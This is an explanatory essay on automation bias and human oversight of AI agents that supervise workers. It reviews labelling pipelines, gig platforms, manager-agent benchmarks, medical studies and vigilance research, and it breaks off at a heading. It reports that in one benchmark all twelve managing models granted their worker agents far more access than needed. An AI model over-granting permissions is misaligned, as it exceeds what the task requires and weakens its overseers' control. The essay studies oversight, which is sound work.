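# Automation Bias and Human Oversight When AI Agents Supervise Many Workers

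## How one human lead, one AI agent and many workers divide the work

Human oversight of AI supervision means that a person checks an AI agent that directs the work of others. The agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. It assigns tasks, checks the results and scores the workers, who may be people or other AI agents. One person, the human lead, is responsible for what the group produces and for the agent's decisions about it.

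The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development uses a wider term, algorithmic management. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) explains it as using software to fully or partly automate the assigning, monitoring and evaluating that managers used to do. The term covers simple scheduling programs as well as agents built on a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). The narrower case here has three layers: workers at the bottom, a supervising agent that does most of the managing, and a human lead on top.

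The human lead may not be able to catch the agent's mistakes. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system and overlook available evidence that it is wrong, and a lead with a large group has little time to look for such evidence.

### One photograph in a labelling project

To train self-driving cars, for example, a company might need street photographs with a box around every cyclist. Many workers draw the boxes from home. A supervising AI agent runs the project day to day, and one human lead is responsible for it.

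The agent sends a worker a photograph and the written guidelines, and the worker draws three boxes and submits them. The agent scores the boxes by comparing them with the guidelines and with its own reading of the picture. It may then pass the photograph, which goes straight into the training set. It may instead return the photograph with a comment, for example that a box has to include the bicycle as well as the rider, and the worker corrects the box and resubmits it. Or it may escalate the case to the human lead for a decision, for example when the picture shows a child on a scooter and the guidelines don't mention scooters. In every case, the score enters the worker's record, which the agent uses to decide how much work the worker gets next week and whether they stay on the project.

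The lead's dashboard shows how many photographs the group has finished, what share the agent returned, and each worker's average score. A separate queue holds the escalations, each with the agent's summary and usually its recommendation. The lead could also open any of the stored photographs that passed, but nothing on the screen gives a reason to. The dashboard's quality figures all come from the agent's own scores, so they can still look good for the week even if the agent has been misreading the guidelines since Monday.

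The worker's boxes and the agent's judgment of them can each be wrong. Suppose the worker overlooked a cyclist behind a parked van. If the agent notices and returns the photograph, the supervision worked. If the agent approves it, that is a *wrong pass*, meaning bad work that the supervising agent lets through. Now suppose the boxes were right, but the agent mistook a reflection in a shop window for a cyclist that the worker had missed. That is a *wrong flag*, meaning good work, or a good worker, that the agent marks as bad.

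A wrong flag hurts a worker who may know that the work was good and can complain, if there is anyone to complain to. Nobody has a reason to complain about a wrong pass. The company pays the worker, and the missing cyclist is discovered only when someone uses the data, if at all. The queue doesn't help much with either error, because it holds the cases in which the agent registered some doubt, and an agent can be confident and mistaken.

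### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

A human lead can oversee the agent in quite different ways. The lead might approve each decision, so that no photograph enters the training set and no worker loses access until the lead agrees. Or the agent's decisions might take effect at once while the lead watches and can stop or reverse them. Or the lead might look only at aggregate results, such as a month of return rates and a sample of finished photographs, and change the rules when something looks wrong.

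Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, distinguish "human-in-the-loop" arrangements, in which most critical decisions need a person, from "human-on-the-loop" ones, in which the person keeps control of the objectives and the agent runs the work from moment to moment. They want to move to the second because coordination is a burden and the person's time is scarce. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a researcher's post, is less committed to any one role. It suggests that the person should sometimes audit, sometimes set goals and sometimes watch for exceptions, and that in low-risk, well-bounded work it may be best to let the AI work without intervention.

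The choice between approval, monitoring and aggregate review determines which errors a lead could see. With approval, a person sees every decision, so the time required grows with the output. Monitoring depends on something alerting the lead to the right case. Aggregate review can reveal a drift that no single photograph would show, but only if the lead independently relabels some of the sample, because otherwise the review just averages the agent's own judgments.

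Real pipelines mix these arrangements. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, used a review agent to check the test tasks that contributors wrote for it. The agent checks each draft against criteria taken from human experts, and the contributor revises and resubmits, possibly several times. Drafts that the agent rates "Accept" or "Strong Accept" go to two human reviewers, who judge them independently. The reviewers are a strong safeguard against bad drafts that the agent wrongly approves, but they never see a good draft that the agent keeps rejecting.

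### Where software already supervises work

The largest example is app-based delivery and ride-hailing, where the workers are people and software decides nearly everything about their working day. About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, and companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire them, assign their tasks, set their pay and fire them (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The practice has spread to cleaning, care work and translation. India has roughly 12 million gig workers, according to a government estimate cited in Hindustan Times' *Gig workers and the digital grind*. In the United States, platforms track workers' location, speed, braking and phone use, and feed the data into scores that affect pay, the flow of job offers and continued access to the app (Sathuluri, 2026, *Why Gig Platform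 Wage Theft is a Governance Crisis*, drawing on a Human Rights Watch investigation).

Workers on these platforms often can't see a human lead. In *The Case for Regulating App-Based Work*, Dumesnil (2026) describes several months of delivering food for an app that allowed a few seconds to accept or decline each order, tracked the acceptance rate, and provided no person to ask. Dumesnil also cites a 2025 Human Rights Watch survey in which over a third of gig workers said a platform had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those deactivations later turned out to be mistakes. A wrong flag of this kind can cut off a worker's income. The survey doesn't measure the software's error rate across all its decisions, though, and some of the mistakes may have started with a customer's false complaint. Not all of this software is an AI agent in the modern sense, and much of it may be closer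 to a set of fixed rules. It is therefore good evidence about the effects on workers but weaker evidence about how a language model would judge them.

The situation in warehouses is similar but less well documented. In Quartz's *The rise of the AI 'algorithmic boss'* (2025), Ben Perreau, who runs a leadership-software firm, says that algorithms in logistics, retail and call centres already "schedule, rate, and route workers", who are also human in this case. He doesn't say how often human managers overrule the software, which would be useful to know.

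Data work for AI companies comes closest to the imagined labelling project. People write prompts, grade a model's answers and label material, usually through a contractor. According to Bianet, a Turkish news site, applicants to some of these contractors first face a video interview with an AI avatar, which analyses their answers and speech patterns. Those who are hired work under time limits, and one worker, whom Bianet calls Victoria, lost pay on any task that ran over. So software handles admission and much of the monitoring. There are still human team leads, but Victoria's rarely answered questions about broken tasks or changing guidelines, and some had put "No DMs!" on their profiles.

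The time limits affect the quality of supervision as well as the workers. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. More than half of those with a set time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A supervising agent that scores only the finished label would record both problems as poor work by the worker.

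In software development the workers are AI agents. An engineer may have one agent plan a task, another write the code and a third review it. According to Goomanovsky's *More AI agents can mean more work for humans*, the engineer then spends a surprising amount of time copying information between them. The engineer still does much of the supervising and has handed only part of the checking to an agent. The Irish Times cites a McKinsey figure that 40% of companies with at least $1 billion in revenue use agents widely, up from 27% a year earlier. It adds that agents tend to go wrong without the crash or error message that other software produces. Directing agents does seem to be a form of management. In a laboratory experiment summarised in NBER's *Leadership Skills*, people who led teams of AI agents well also tended to lead human teams well.

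Cases with all three layers in full are harder to find. In these, one agent runs the work and manages the staff under a human owner. Andon Market, a shop with an AI agent as its manager, is one example.

### The manager-agent proposal

Masters and colleagues at the London company DeepFlow set out the full version of this division of work as a research problem. Their "manager agent" takes a broad goal from a human stakeholder, breaks it into a graph of interdependent tasks, assigns the tasks to people and AI workers, tracks progress, changes the plan when circumstances change, and keeps the stakeholder informed.

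They model this as a partially observable stochastic game, a mathematical description of several decision-makers who act in a shared environment, each with incomplete information and its own goals. The state of the project is a tuple $\langle G, W, C, X, U\rangle$: the task graph, the workers, the messages between them, the documents and other outputs so far, and the stakeholder's weights on criteria such as cost, speed and quality. The manager, which is the supervising agent, sees the task graph and the messages. It may not see the weights $U$ or the contents of $X$, and has to use an action to inspect a task before it can see what a worker produced. The manager may therefore supervise without seeing the work itself, which leaves the human lead two steps away from it.

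To test the idea, they built a simulator with 20 workflows, including an airline route launch, a banking licence application, a product recall, a contract negotiation, a workforce restructuring and the accreditation of a British university. The human workers are simulated. Workers join and leave partway through, and in some workflows the stakeholder's priorities also shift, typically from speed to quality to compliance. They tested three types of manager, all using GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. One picked its type of action at random. Another reasoned step by step before each action. The third read the plan once at the start, gave every task to the worker who seemed most suitable, and did no further managing.

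The third version scored highest on finished deliverables, averaging 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.31 for the step-by-step manager and 0.14 for the random one. Masters and colleagues take this as a sign that managerial interventions can do active harm. But the step-by-step manager kept to the project's constraints better (0.59 against 0.48), most clearly in documentation- and audit-heavy work such as the contract and the accreditation. It was also slow, averaging 47 simulated hours per workflow, largely because tasks queued behind the simulated humans.

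The step-by-step manager completed about 80% of the tasks in its own graph but earned less than a third of the available credit for deliverables. This should worry a human lead, because a dashboard that counted completed tasks would have looked fine. GPT-5 was a better planner than its predecessor GPT-4.1, splitting tasks into parts 217 times across the runs compared with 15, but it checked on status 15 times compared with GPT-4.1's 126. GPT-5 finished more of the deliverables and did about as well as GPT-4.1 on constraints and on dealing with the stakeholder.

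These results all come from simulations in which a language model graded most of the deliverables, and GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models. Newer tests put stronger models in charge, though only of AI workers. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models create and direct their own workers in 41 scenarios, and used automatic checks instead of a grading model. The managing model could read only text, so it had to delegate anything that involved an image or a recording. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, completed 74% of the tasks. All twelve gave their workers far more access than they needed. On average, the workers opened fewer than half of the files they had permission to open.

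AI agents are still weak at assigning work under load. *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave five agent systems a stream of computing tasks to manage on one shared machine. When twenty tasks arrived over an hour, every system scored 13 to 23 points lower out of 100 than it did on the same tasks one by one. Four of the five could solve the tasks well enough, but they lost points because they never started some tasks, left some unfinished, or finished some only after overrunning the memory limit. A fixed rule of running two tasks at a time came within four points of the best policy in which the agent did the managing. This is consistent with the earlier success of the manager that assigned everything once and then stopped.

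Those results are about assigning work. The closest test of returning it for revision is *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026). Teams of AI agents wrote market reports on 43 laptops, once with a manager that could require a worker to revise and once with a manager that could only comment. A panel of five language models rated the reports from the comment-only teams as more useful (by 0.42 standard deviations) and clearer, though the evidence for clarity was weaker. The first drafts were no different. When the manager demanded a revision, the writing agent typically kept 88% of its text and added words like "may" and "could". A human labeller may dispute a wrong flag, but these agents complied and weakened their claims.

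Agachan and colleagues conclude that letting a manager return work helps when the manager can verify something and hurts when it can only give an opinion. Their experiment provides stronger evidence for the harm than for the benefit, because the checkable part of the reports, the laptop specifications, was almost perfect in both versions and left a verifying manager almost nothing to fix. Two human raters who compared 20 pairs of reports also disagreed about which were better.

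### The case for letting an agent supervise

The labelling company still has good reasons to use its agent. A human supervisor of a large group can look closely at only a small share of the photographs, while the agent can look at all of them and tell a worker who misreads the guidelines about the mistake the same morning. *Continual Learning Exam* gives coverage and consistency as reasons for using a review agent. Its team can also add a recurring problem to the agent's criteria so that later authors benefit.

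Human supervisors also fail. *Human Tool* (2026), a proposal for AI-led teams that call on people when needed, cites research in which coordination breaks down because human attention, communication and consistency are limited. Victoria's team leads are an example. Human supervisors also give the easy photographs to their friends. Roman Eloshvili, whose company sells AI management services, tells Quartz that "in theory, algorithms apply rules more consistently than biased humans". He has a commercial interest in this claim and qualifies it with "in theory", but it is plausible for rules that leave little to interpretation. Some experimental support comes from a pre-registered study cited by Agachan and colleagues, which shares an author with their own, in which an AI manager raised the performance of human teams. That manager worked only by communicating, so the result supports using an agent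 to coordinate work but leaves open whether an agent should score or discipline anyone.

Consistency also has a drawback, which is often left out of the argument for it. If ten human team leads run the labelling project and one misreads the rule on scooters, about a tenth of the scooters will be labelled wrong, and the mismatch between teams may reveal the error. If a single agent misreads the rule, all the scooters will be labelled wrong in the same way, and there is no second team to compare with. Masters and colleagues would answer that the agent's log records every assignment and message, so the company can trace the error and correct it everywhere at once. The log is a real advantage over ten people's memories, but only after the human lead notices that something is wrong.

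## Automation bias: what it is and what experiments have measured

The human lead usually has some evidence besides the supervising agent's report, such as the photograph or a worker's objection. A lead with automation bias follows the agent despite that evidence, or assumes nothing is wrong because the agent hasn't raised a problem.

The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues studied automation bias in simulated cockpits during the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on that work, distinguishes two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system didn't point it out. A *commission error* is doing what the system says although other available evidence contradicts it. In the labelling project, a lead makes an omission error if they review a photograph the agent passed and miss the cyclist behind the van because the agent didn't flag a problem. They make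 a commission error if they confirm a worker's removal while that worker's good labels are open in the next window.

Each photograph is available in the sense that a lead can open it with a click, but nobody can open all five thousand in an afternoon. Running out of time before reaching the bad photograph is a different problem from deferring to the agent.

*Complacency* means monitoring too little, as when the lead stops opening photographs because the last few hundred were fine. This can go on for months without harm if the agent makes no mistakes. Automation bias instead concerns how the lead uses the evidence in a particular decision. The two overlap, since a complacent lead will eventually make omission errors, but a lead can also study every case closely and still defer to the agent at each disagreement. Alberdi (2009) argues that when people miss what an alerting tool missed, the cause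 may be how they decide under uncertainty rather than complacency, which often seems the natural explanation. If a tool catches nine cancers in ten, its failure to flag a faint shadow is some evidence that the shadow is harmless, so a radiologist might call it harmless even after giving it full attention.

A lead can also rely on the agent too little and overrule a correct score. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the possibilities by what the person thought before seeing the advice:

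| First judgment | AI advice | Person switches | Person doesn't switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | Incorrect self-reliance |

If the person and the AI agreed from the start, we can't tell from the outcome whether the person relied on the AI. The scheme also requires the person to form a judgment before seeing the AI's, but in the labelling project the lead usually sees the agent's score first.

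Studies differ in how strictly they count automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology paper, describes a strict measure that counts only cases where wrong advice overturns a correct judgment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with doctors training in breast imaging, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This looser measure gives higher figures because it includes doctors who would have made the same mistake alone.

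### An agent that is right 98% of the time

Suppose an agent's scores are right 98% of the time. It has marked down a worker's work on a photograph for supposedly missing a cyclist, and the lead has to decide whether the mark should stand.

Suppose first that the lead has only the score. One score in fifty is wrong, and the lead can't tell whether this is one of them, so accepting it is sensible. If it turns out to be wrong, the lead was unlucky. Calling that automation bias would stretch the term to cover any reliance on something fallible.

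If the screen also shows the photograph, and the "cyclist" is plainly a reflection in a shop window, a lead who accepts the score shows automation bias. The agent's good record doesn't justify accepting it, because the 98% describes the agent's scores in general and the photograph is evidence about this one.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between, and some arithmetic helps. Before any other evidence comes in, the odds that the agent is right are 49 to 1. Let $L$ be how many times more likely the contrary evidence is when the agent is wrong than when it is right. Then

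$$\frac{P(\text{agent wrong}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{agent right}\mid\text{evidence})}=\frac{L}{49}.$$

A clear view of a reflection might have an $L$ of 1,000, which makes the agent about 95% likely to be wrong. A complaint from the worker is weaker evidence, because people also complain about fair scores. If complaints are ten times as likely after a wrong score as after a right one, the agent is still 83% likely to be right, and a lead who had to decide on the spot should side with it. But opening the photograph takes only a few seconds, and a one-in-six chance of punishing good work justifies doing so. Skipping that check is automation bias, even if the score turns out to be right.

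When an agent is right 98% of the time, a lead who accepts all its answers without checking is also right 98% of the time, so a good record is little evidence that the lead is checking. Experimenters therefore plant wrong advice in cases where they know the answer. The agent's 98% accuracy can also be misleading, because if 2% of the photographs are bad, an agent that passes every photograph is right 98% of the time and catches none of the bad ones.

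### Students and pilots in the simulator

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave 80 students the same simulated flights and compared the half who had a computer aid with the half who did not. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. The aid announced these events and told students what to press.

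The eight flights, each a little over eight minutes long, contained 100 events. The aid stayed silent on six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not flag, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though gauges they knew to be accurate contradicted it. This fits the definition of automation bias unusually well, because the contrary evidence was perfect and in plain view. A lead judging a photograph has no evidence as reliable as those gauges, so deferring is more often reasonable for the lead, and harder to recognise as bias when it is unreasonable.

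Over all 100 events, the aided students averaged 88.7 correct responses and the unaided students 83.7, according to Skitka's NASA report. The abstract of the 1999 paper reports that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, which is true for the events on which the aid failed.

But a machine that carried out every instruction from the aid would have got 88 of the 100 events right. The students caught between five and six of the aid's twelve failures but got about five of its correct calls wrong, so the net gain was less than one correct response per hundred events. They were busy with the joystick and had nothing at stake. Even so, a company that puts a human lead over an agent might want to subtract the errors the lead introduces from the errors the lead catches.

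The students followed the aid even though they underestimated it, estimating that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. Blind faith in the aid therefore doesn't explain the result very well. Students who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots made the same sort of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights on which the engine display falsely indicated a fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators to check, but virtually all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. Asking human leads whether they check the agent's work may therefore reveal only what they believe they do.

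A second pair of eyes didn't help either. In another experiment, Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 48 pairs fly together, and found no significant difference in either kind of error. The co-pilots also had a stack of multiplication problems to get through, so they were hardly full-time monitors. (Explaining the two errors beforehand did reduce commission errors.)

### Radiologists with a made-up AI

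Reading a mammogram takes judgment, as checking a label often does, and no instrument can give the right answer. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists could come to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

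| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures around 80% are the radiologists' accuracy with a correct answer already on the screen, not their normal accuracy. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many of the twelve images the same people would have got wrong alone. They weren't simply copying, since they chose a different category about a fifth of the time even when the suggested one was right. Wrong suggestions swayed the least experienced readers most, particularly towards a more alarming category than the image warranted.

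Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, accepts that the experiment shows radiologists are susceptible to automation bias, but does not accept that it measures the effect in a clinic. The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI, and they made far more of them wrong than a system in clinical use would. No patient depended on the answers. The high error rate could even have made the radiologists warier than usual. A human lead whose agent errs once in fifty cases gets fewer reminders that it can be wrong.

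An eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews shows the matching omission error. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity, meaning the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also fixed their eyes on those images less often and for shorter periods, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. This study does have an unaided baseline, but with ten readers and a deliberately error-heavy set of cases, the 32-point drop is only a rough figure. It is the nearest medical equivalent of a wrong pass, because the experts looked less carefully when the system raised no alarm.

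Experience helped the mammogram readers somewhat, and in one study of brain scans it seems to have protected the most experienced readers completely. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers assess scans, some of which the AI had falsely marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share dropped from 60% to 47%. The most experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both times, but each group contributed only 30 such readings per condition, which is too few to rule out a modest effect on the experts. For the labelling company, this is an argument for choosing a lead who has labelled a lot of street photographs.

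### Explanations and AI training

If a lead can't tell when the agent is wrong, an obvious remedy is to have the agent give its reasons. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this idea on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate AI, and three with a deliberately biased AI. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the AI.

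Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The accurate AI raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. The biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. That improvement of about two points could easily be chance, since its confidence interval runs from a small harm to a benefit of 7.2 points. The heat maps therefore could not have fully offset the biased AI's harm, though they may have reduced it modestly.

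University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes X-rays on which the model was actually responding to age. The heat maps clearly highlighted bone instead of lung, but some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Unlike the readers in the eye-tracking study, who looked too little, these clinicians had the warning in colour on the screen and either didn't understand it or gave it too little weight.

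*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies this research to language models that audit software, reports that, in studies of people, explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem unaided. If a supervising agent draws an arrow to the cyclist a worker missed, the lead can check it in a second. But checking a fluent paragraph that justifies a low monthly score by citing the worker's inconsistency would require the lead to reopen a month of photographs.

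Training people to use AI isn't a complete defence either. In the summer of 2025, the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to critically evaluate a language model's output. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no inserted errors, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment.

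Only half of the treatment group's cases contained errors, so the harm on those cases was probably larger than the average suggests. But the comparison group received good advice rather than none, so some of the 14-point gap reflects the benefit of that advice. As Sánchez points out, the trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it. A newer model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but that matters less here because the trial measured how physicians respond to errors that the researchers wrote into the advice.

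The problem may not be limited to advice from machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A lead might therefore be no better at catching errors made by a confident human deputy than those made by an AI agent.

### Recommendations about people

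Judgments about workers often can't be checked against an eventual outcome or a right answer, as medical judgments can be against a patient's recovery or the correct reading of a scan. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose job candidates with the help of AI recommendations, some of them racially biased. Each list had five candidates: two white men, two men who were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and one person without the right qualifications, whom the researchers included to disguise the experiment's purpose (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025).

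Without an AI, or with a neutral one, the participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI moderately favoured one group, so did the participants. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that when the AI was severely biased, they picked its preferred candidates about 90% of the time. Some participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could still be influenced by them.

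Any single choice in this experiment might look like reasonable reliance on the AI. If two candidates are about equally good, taking the AI's suggestion seems harmless, and nothing in either résumé contradicts it. The evidence against the AI is in the pattern across many lists, which someone who judges one list at a time may never notice. A human lead who confirms a supervising agent's low scores one worker at a time is in much the same position. The lead would have to compare groups of workers to find out, for example, that the agent marks down those who write their comments in second-language English.

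The experiment is limited as a guide for leads because its participants chose among strangers on paper. A lead who has worked with someone for a year knows things that aren't reflected in a score. But in a large remote group, the lead may know most of the workers only by name.

### What strengthens and weakens the effect

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, finds that automation bias persists with AI tools, and that its size and duration seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. It also identifies a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of the bias. A company can make those shortcuts more or less attractive.

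In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this on work much like the labelling project. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. In some versions, anyone who rejected a figure also had to supply the correct one. This requirement made people less likely to reject figures, and they accepted more wrong ones. Many real review screens have the same fault, because reviewers can approve with one click but must fill in a form to disagree.

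The strongest predictor of performance was participants' attitudes towards AI and automation, which Beck and colleagues had measured in a separate survey a week before the task. Sceptics found more of the errors and were more accurate overall than enthusiasts. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. Each participant checked only ten items, so the experiment doesn't show whether sceptics would keep their advantage over thousands of items.

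The lack of an effect from money is relevant to a dispute about why studies of automation bias disagree. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. Five of the nine that did used online crowdworkers on problems in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that much of the measured bias comes from people with no incentive to check.

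Motivation probably matters, but if so, the bonus in *Bias in the Loop* should have helped more than it did. The crowdworkers also lacked knowledge, and the mammogram and aneurysm studies both suggest that knowledge protects people. Even so, the radiologists and hospital clinicians followed bad advice on tasks close to their daily work, though no real patients were waiting. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a meta-analysis of a small set of clinical experiments in which wrong computer advice raised the likelihood of a wrong judgment by 26%, well below what the mammogram figures alone might suggest.

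Being busy may also cause automation bias, but the evidence is less clear. In most research on the bias, people do several things at once, like the students with their joystick and gauges. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that the bias also appears when people have only one task, which may mean that the difficulty of checking is a cause by itself. The evidence on time pressure is also ambiguous.

Some evidence comes from real clinics. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes the use of a language model in 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers found harmful recommendations from the model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final record. Clinicians stopped a little under half, although some may have reached the wrong conclusion without the model. The reviewers also found 118 visits in which an existing risk was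 fully dealt with. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after two weeks.

### Ignoring good advice

People can also judge a machine too harshly. Beck and colleagues cite research on *algorithm aversion*, in which people rejected an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperformed humans overall. A lead who catches the agent in one error about a scooter might overrule its sound scores for the next month. Some workers would then be judged less fairly than if the lead had kept the agent's scores.

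In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, fifty physicians worked through complex cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had it would have done better by copying its answers. The trial didn't measure why access helped so little, but the physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that went against their first impression.

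In breast screening, however, a real AI has clearly helped. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, also in Sánchez's review, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. It also cut the reading workload by 44%. The radiologists may well have shown some automation bias, but the AI was right often enough for the benefits to outweigh it, much as the students with the aid still scored higher overall.

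Sánchez offers an explanation for why AI helped in the screening trial but made little difference to the physicians with GPT-4. In screening, the AI points to a spot on an image, and the radiologist can check it by looking there. GPT-4 offered a whole diagnosis in fluent prose, and checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. When advice is that hard to check, people can't easily tell which of it to take, and may reject the good along with the bad. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a human lead will do fairly well with a flag like "no box around the cyclist at the left edge" and badly with one like "this worker has become careless".

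## How attention falls over a long run of approvals

Most experiments on automation bias ended after a hundred cases or fewer. The human lead of the labelling project might have to decide two hundred escalations a day for months, and approval is the right decision in nearly all of them.

Over a long run of approvals, attention can weaken because reviewers lose vigilance, form habits and rarely see a problem. Vigilance, the ability to stay alert for an occasional signal, can fall within an hour of continuous watching and recover after a rest. Habit builds up as approvals go through without trouble, and a weekend off may not undo it. Rarity affects even someone rested and new to the job, because people are more likely to miss things they seldom come across. A long day at the escalation queue can involve all three, but a coffee break would probably help only with vigilance.

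### Loss of vigilance

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. After about half an hour they began to miss more of the jumps. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed.

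Psychologists still disagree about what exactly declines. They usually describe the problem with signal detection theory, in which each case gives the watcher a noisy impression of how bad it looks. The impressions from good cases and from bad ones form two overlapping bell curves. *Sensitivity*, $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The *criterion*, $c$, is how bad a case has to look before the watcher reports it, measured from the midpoint between the curves. With $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution,

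$$P(\text{catching a bad case})=\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right),\qquad P(\text{false alarm})=\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2}-c\right).$$

Suppose that in the morning a lead catches 84% of the agent's errors and wrongly overrules 16% of its good decisions ($d'=2$, $c=0$). By the afternoon the lead catches only 69% of the errors. If the lead has become worse at telling good decisions from bad ($d'=1$), wrong overrulings will have risen to 31%, but if the lead has only become more reluctant to overrule ($c=0.5$), they will have fallen to 7%. Klein and Feltmate describe experiments that support each account, and add that a watcher may stop looking part of the time, which would reduce both correct and wrong overrulings.

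The decline may also be weaker outside the laboratory. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in the English screening programme. The experts set their own pace and took breaks when they liked. The share of cancers they caught didn't fall over the course of 200 women's mammograms read without a break of 20 minutes or more. Their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because of fewer false alarms. In part of the data, two experts read the same women's mammograms in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern, so easier cases at the end can't explain it.

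In the formula, this looks like a rise in $c$ that happened to do little harm. Such a rise may do more harm elsewhere. An earlier Norwegian study, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, found a small fall in detected cancers and a larger fall in false alarms.

A lead who works through a queue of escalations controls the pace, as the mammogram experts did, while one who watches a live dashboard for problems is closer to Mackworth's observers. The classic half-hour decline is therefore a better argument against long stretches of monitoring than against long stretches of case review. However, the lead of a labelling project has neither a breast-screening expert's training nor the possibility of missing a cancer to keep them focused.

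### The habit of approving

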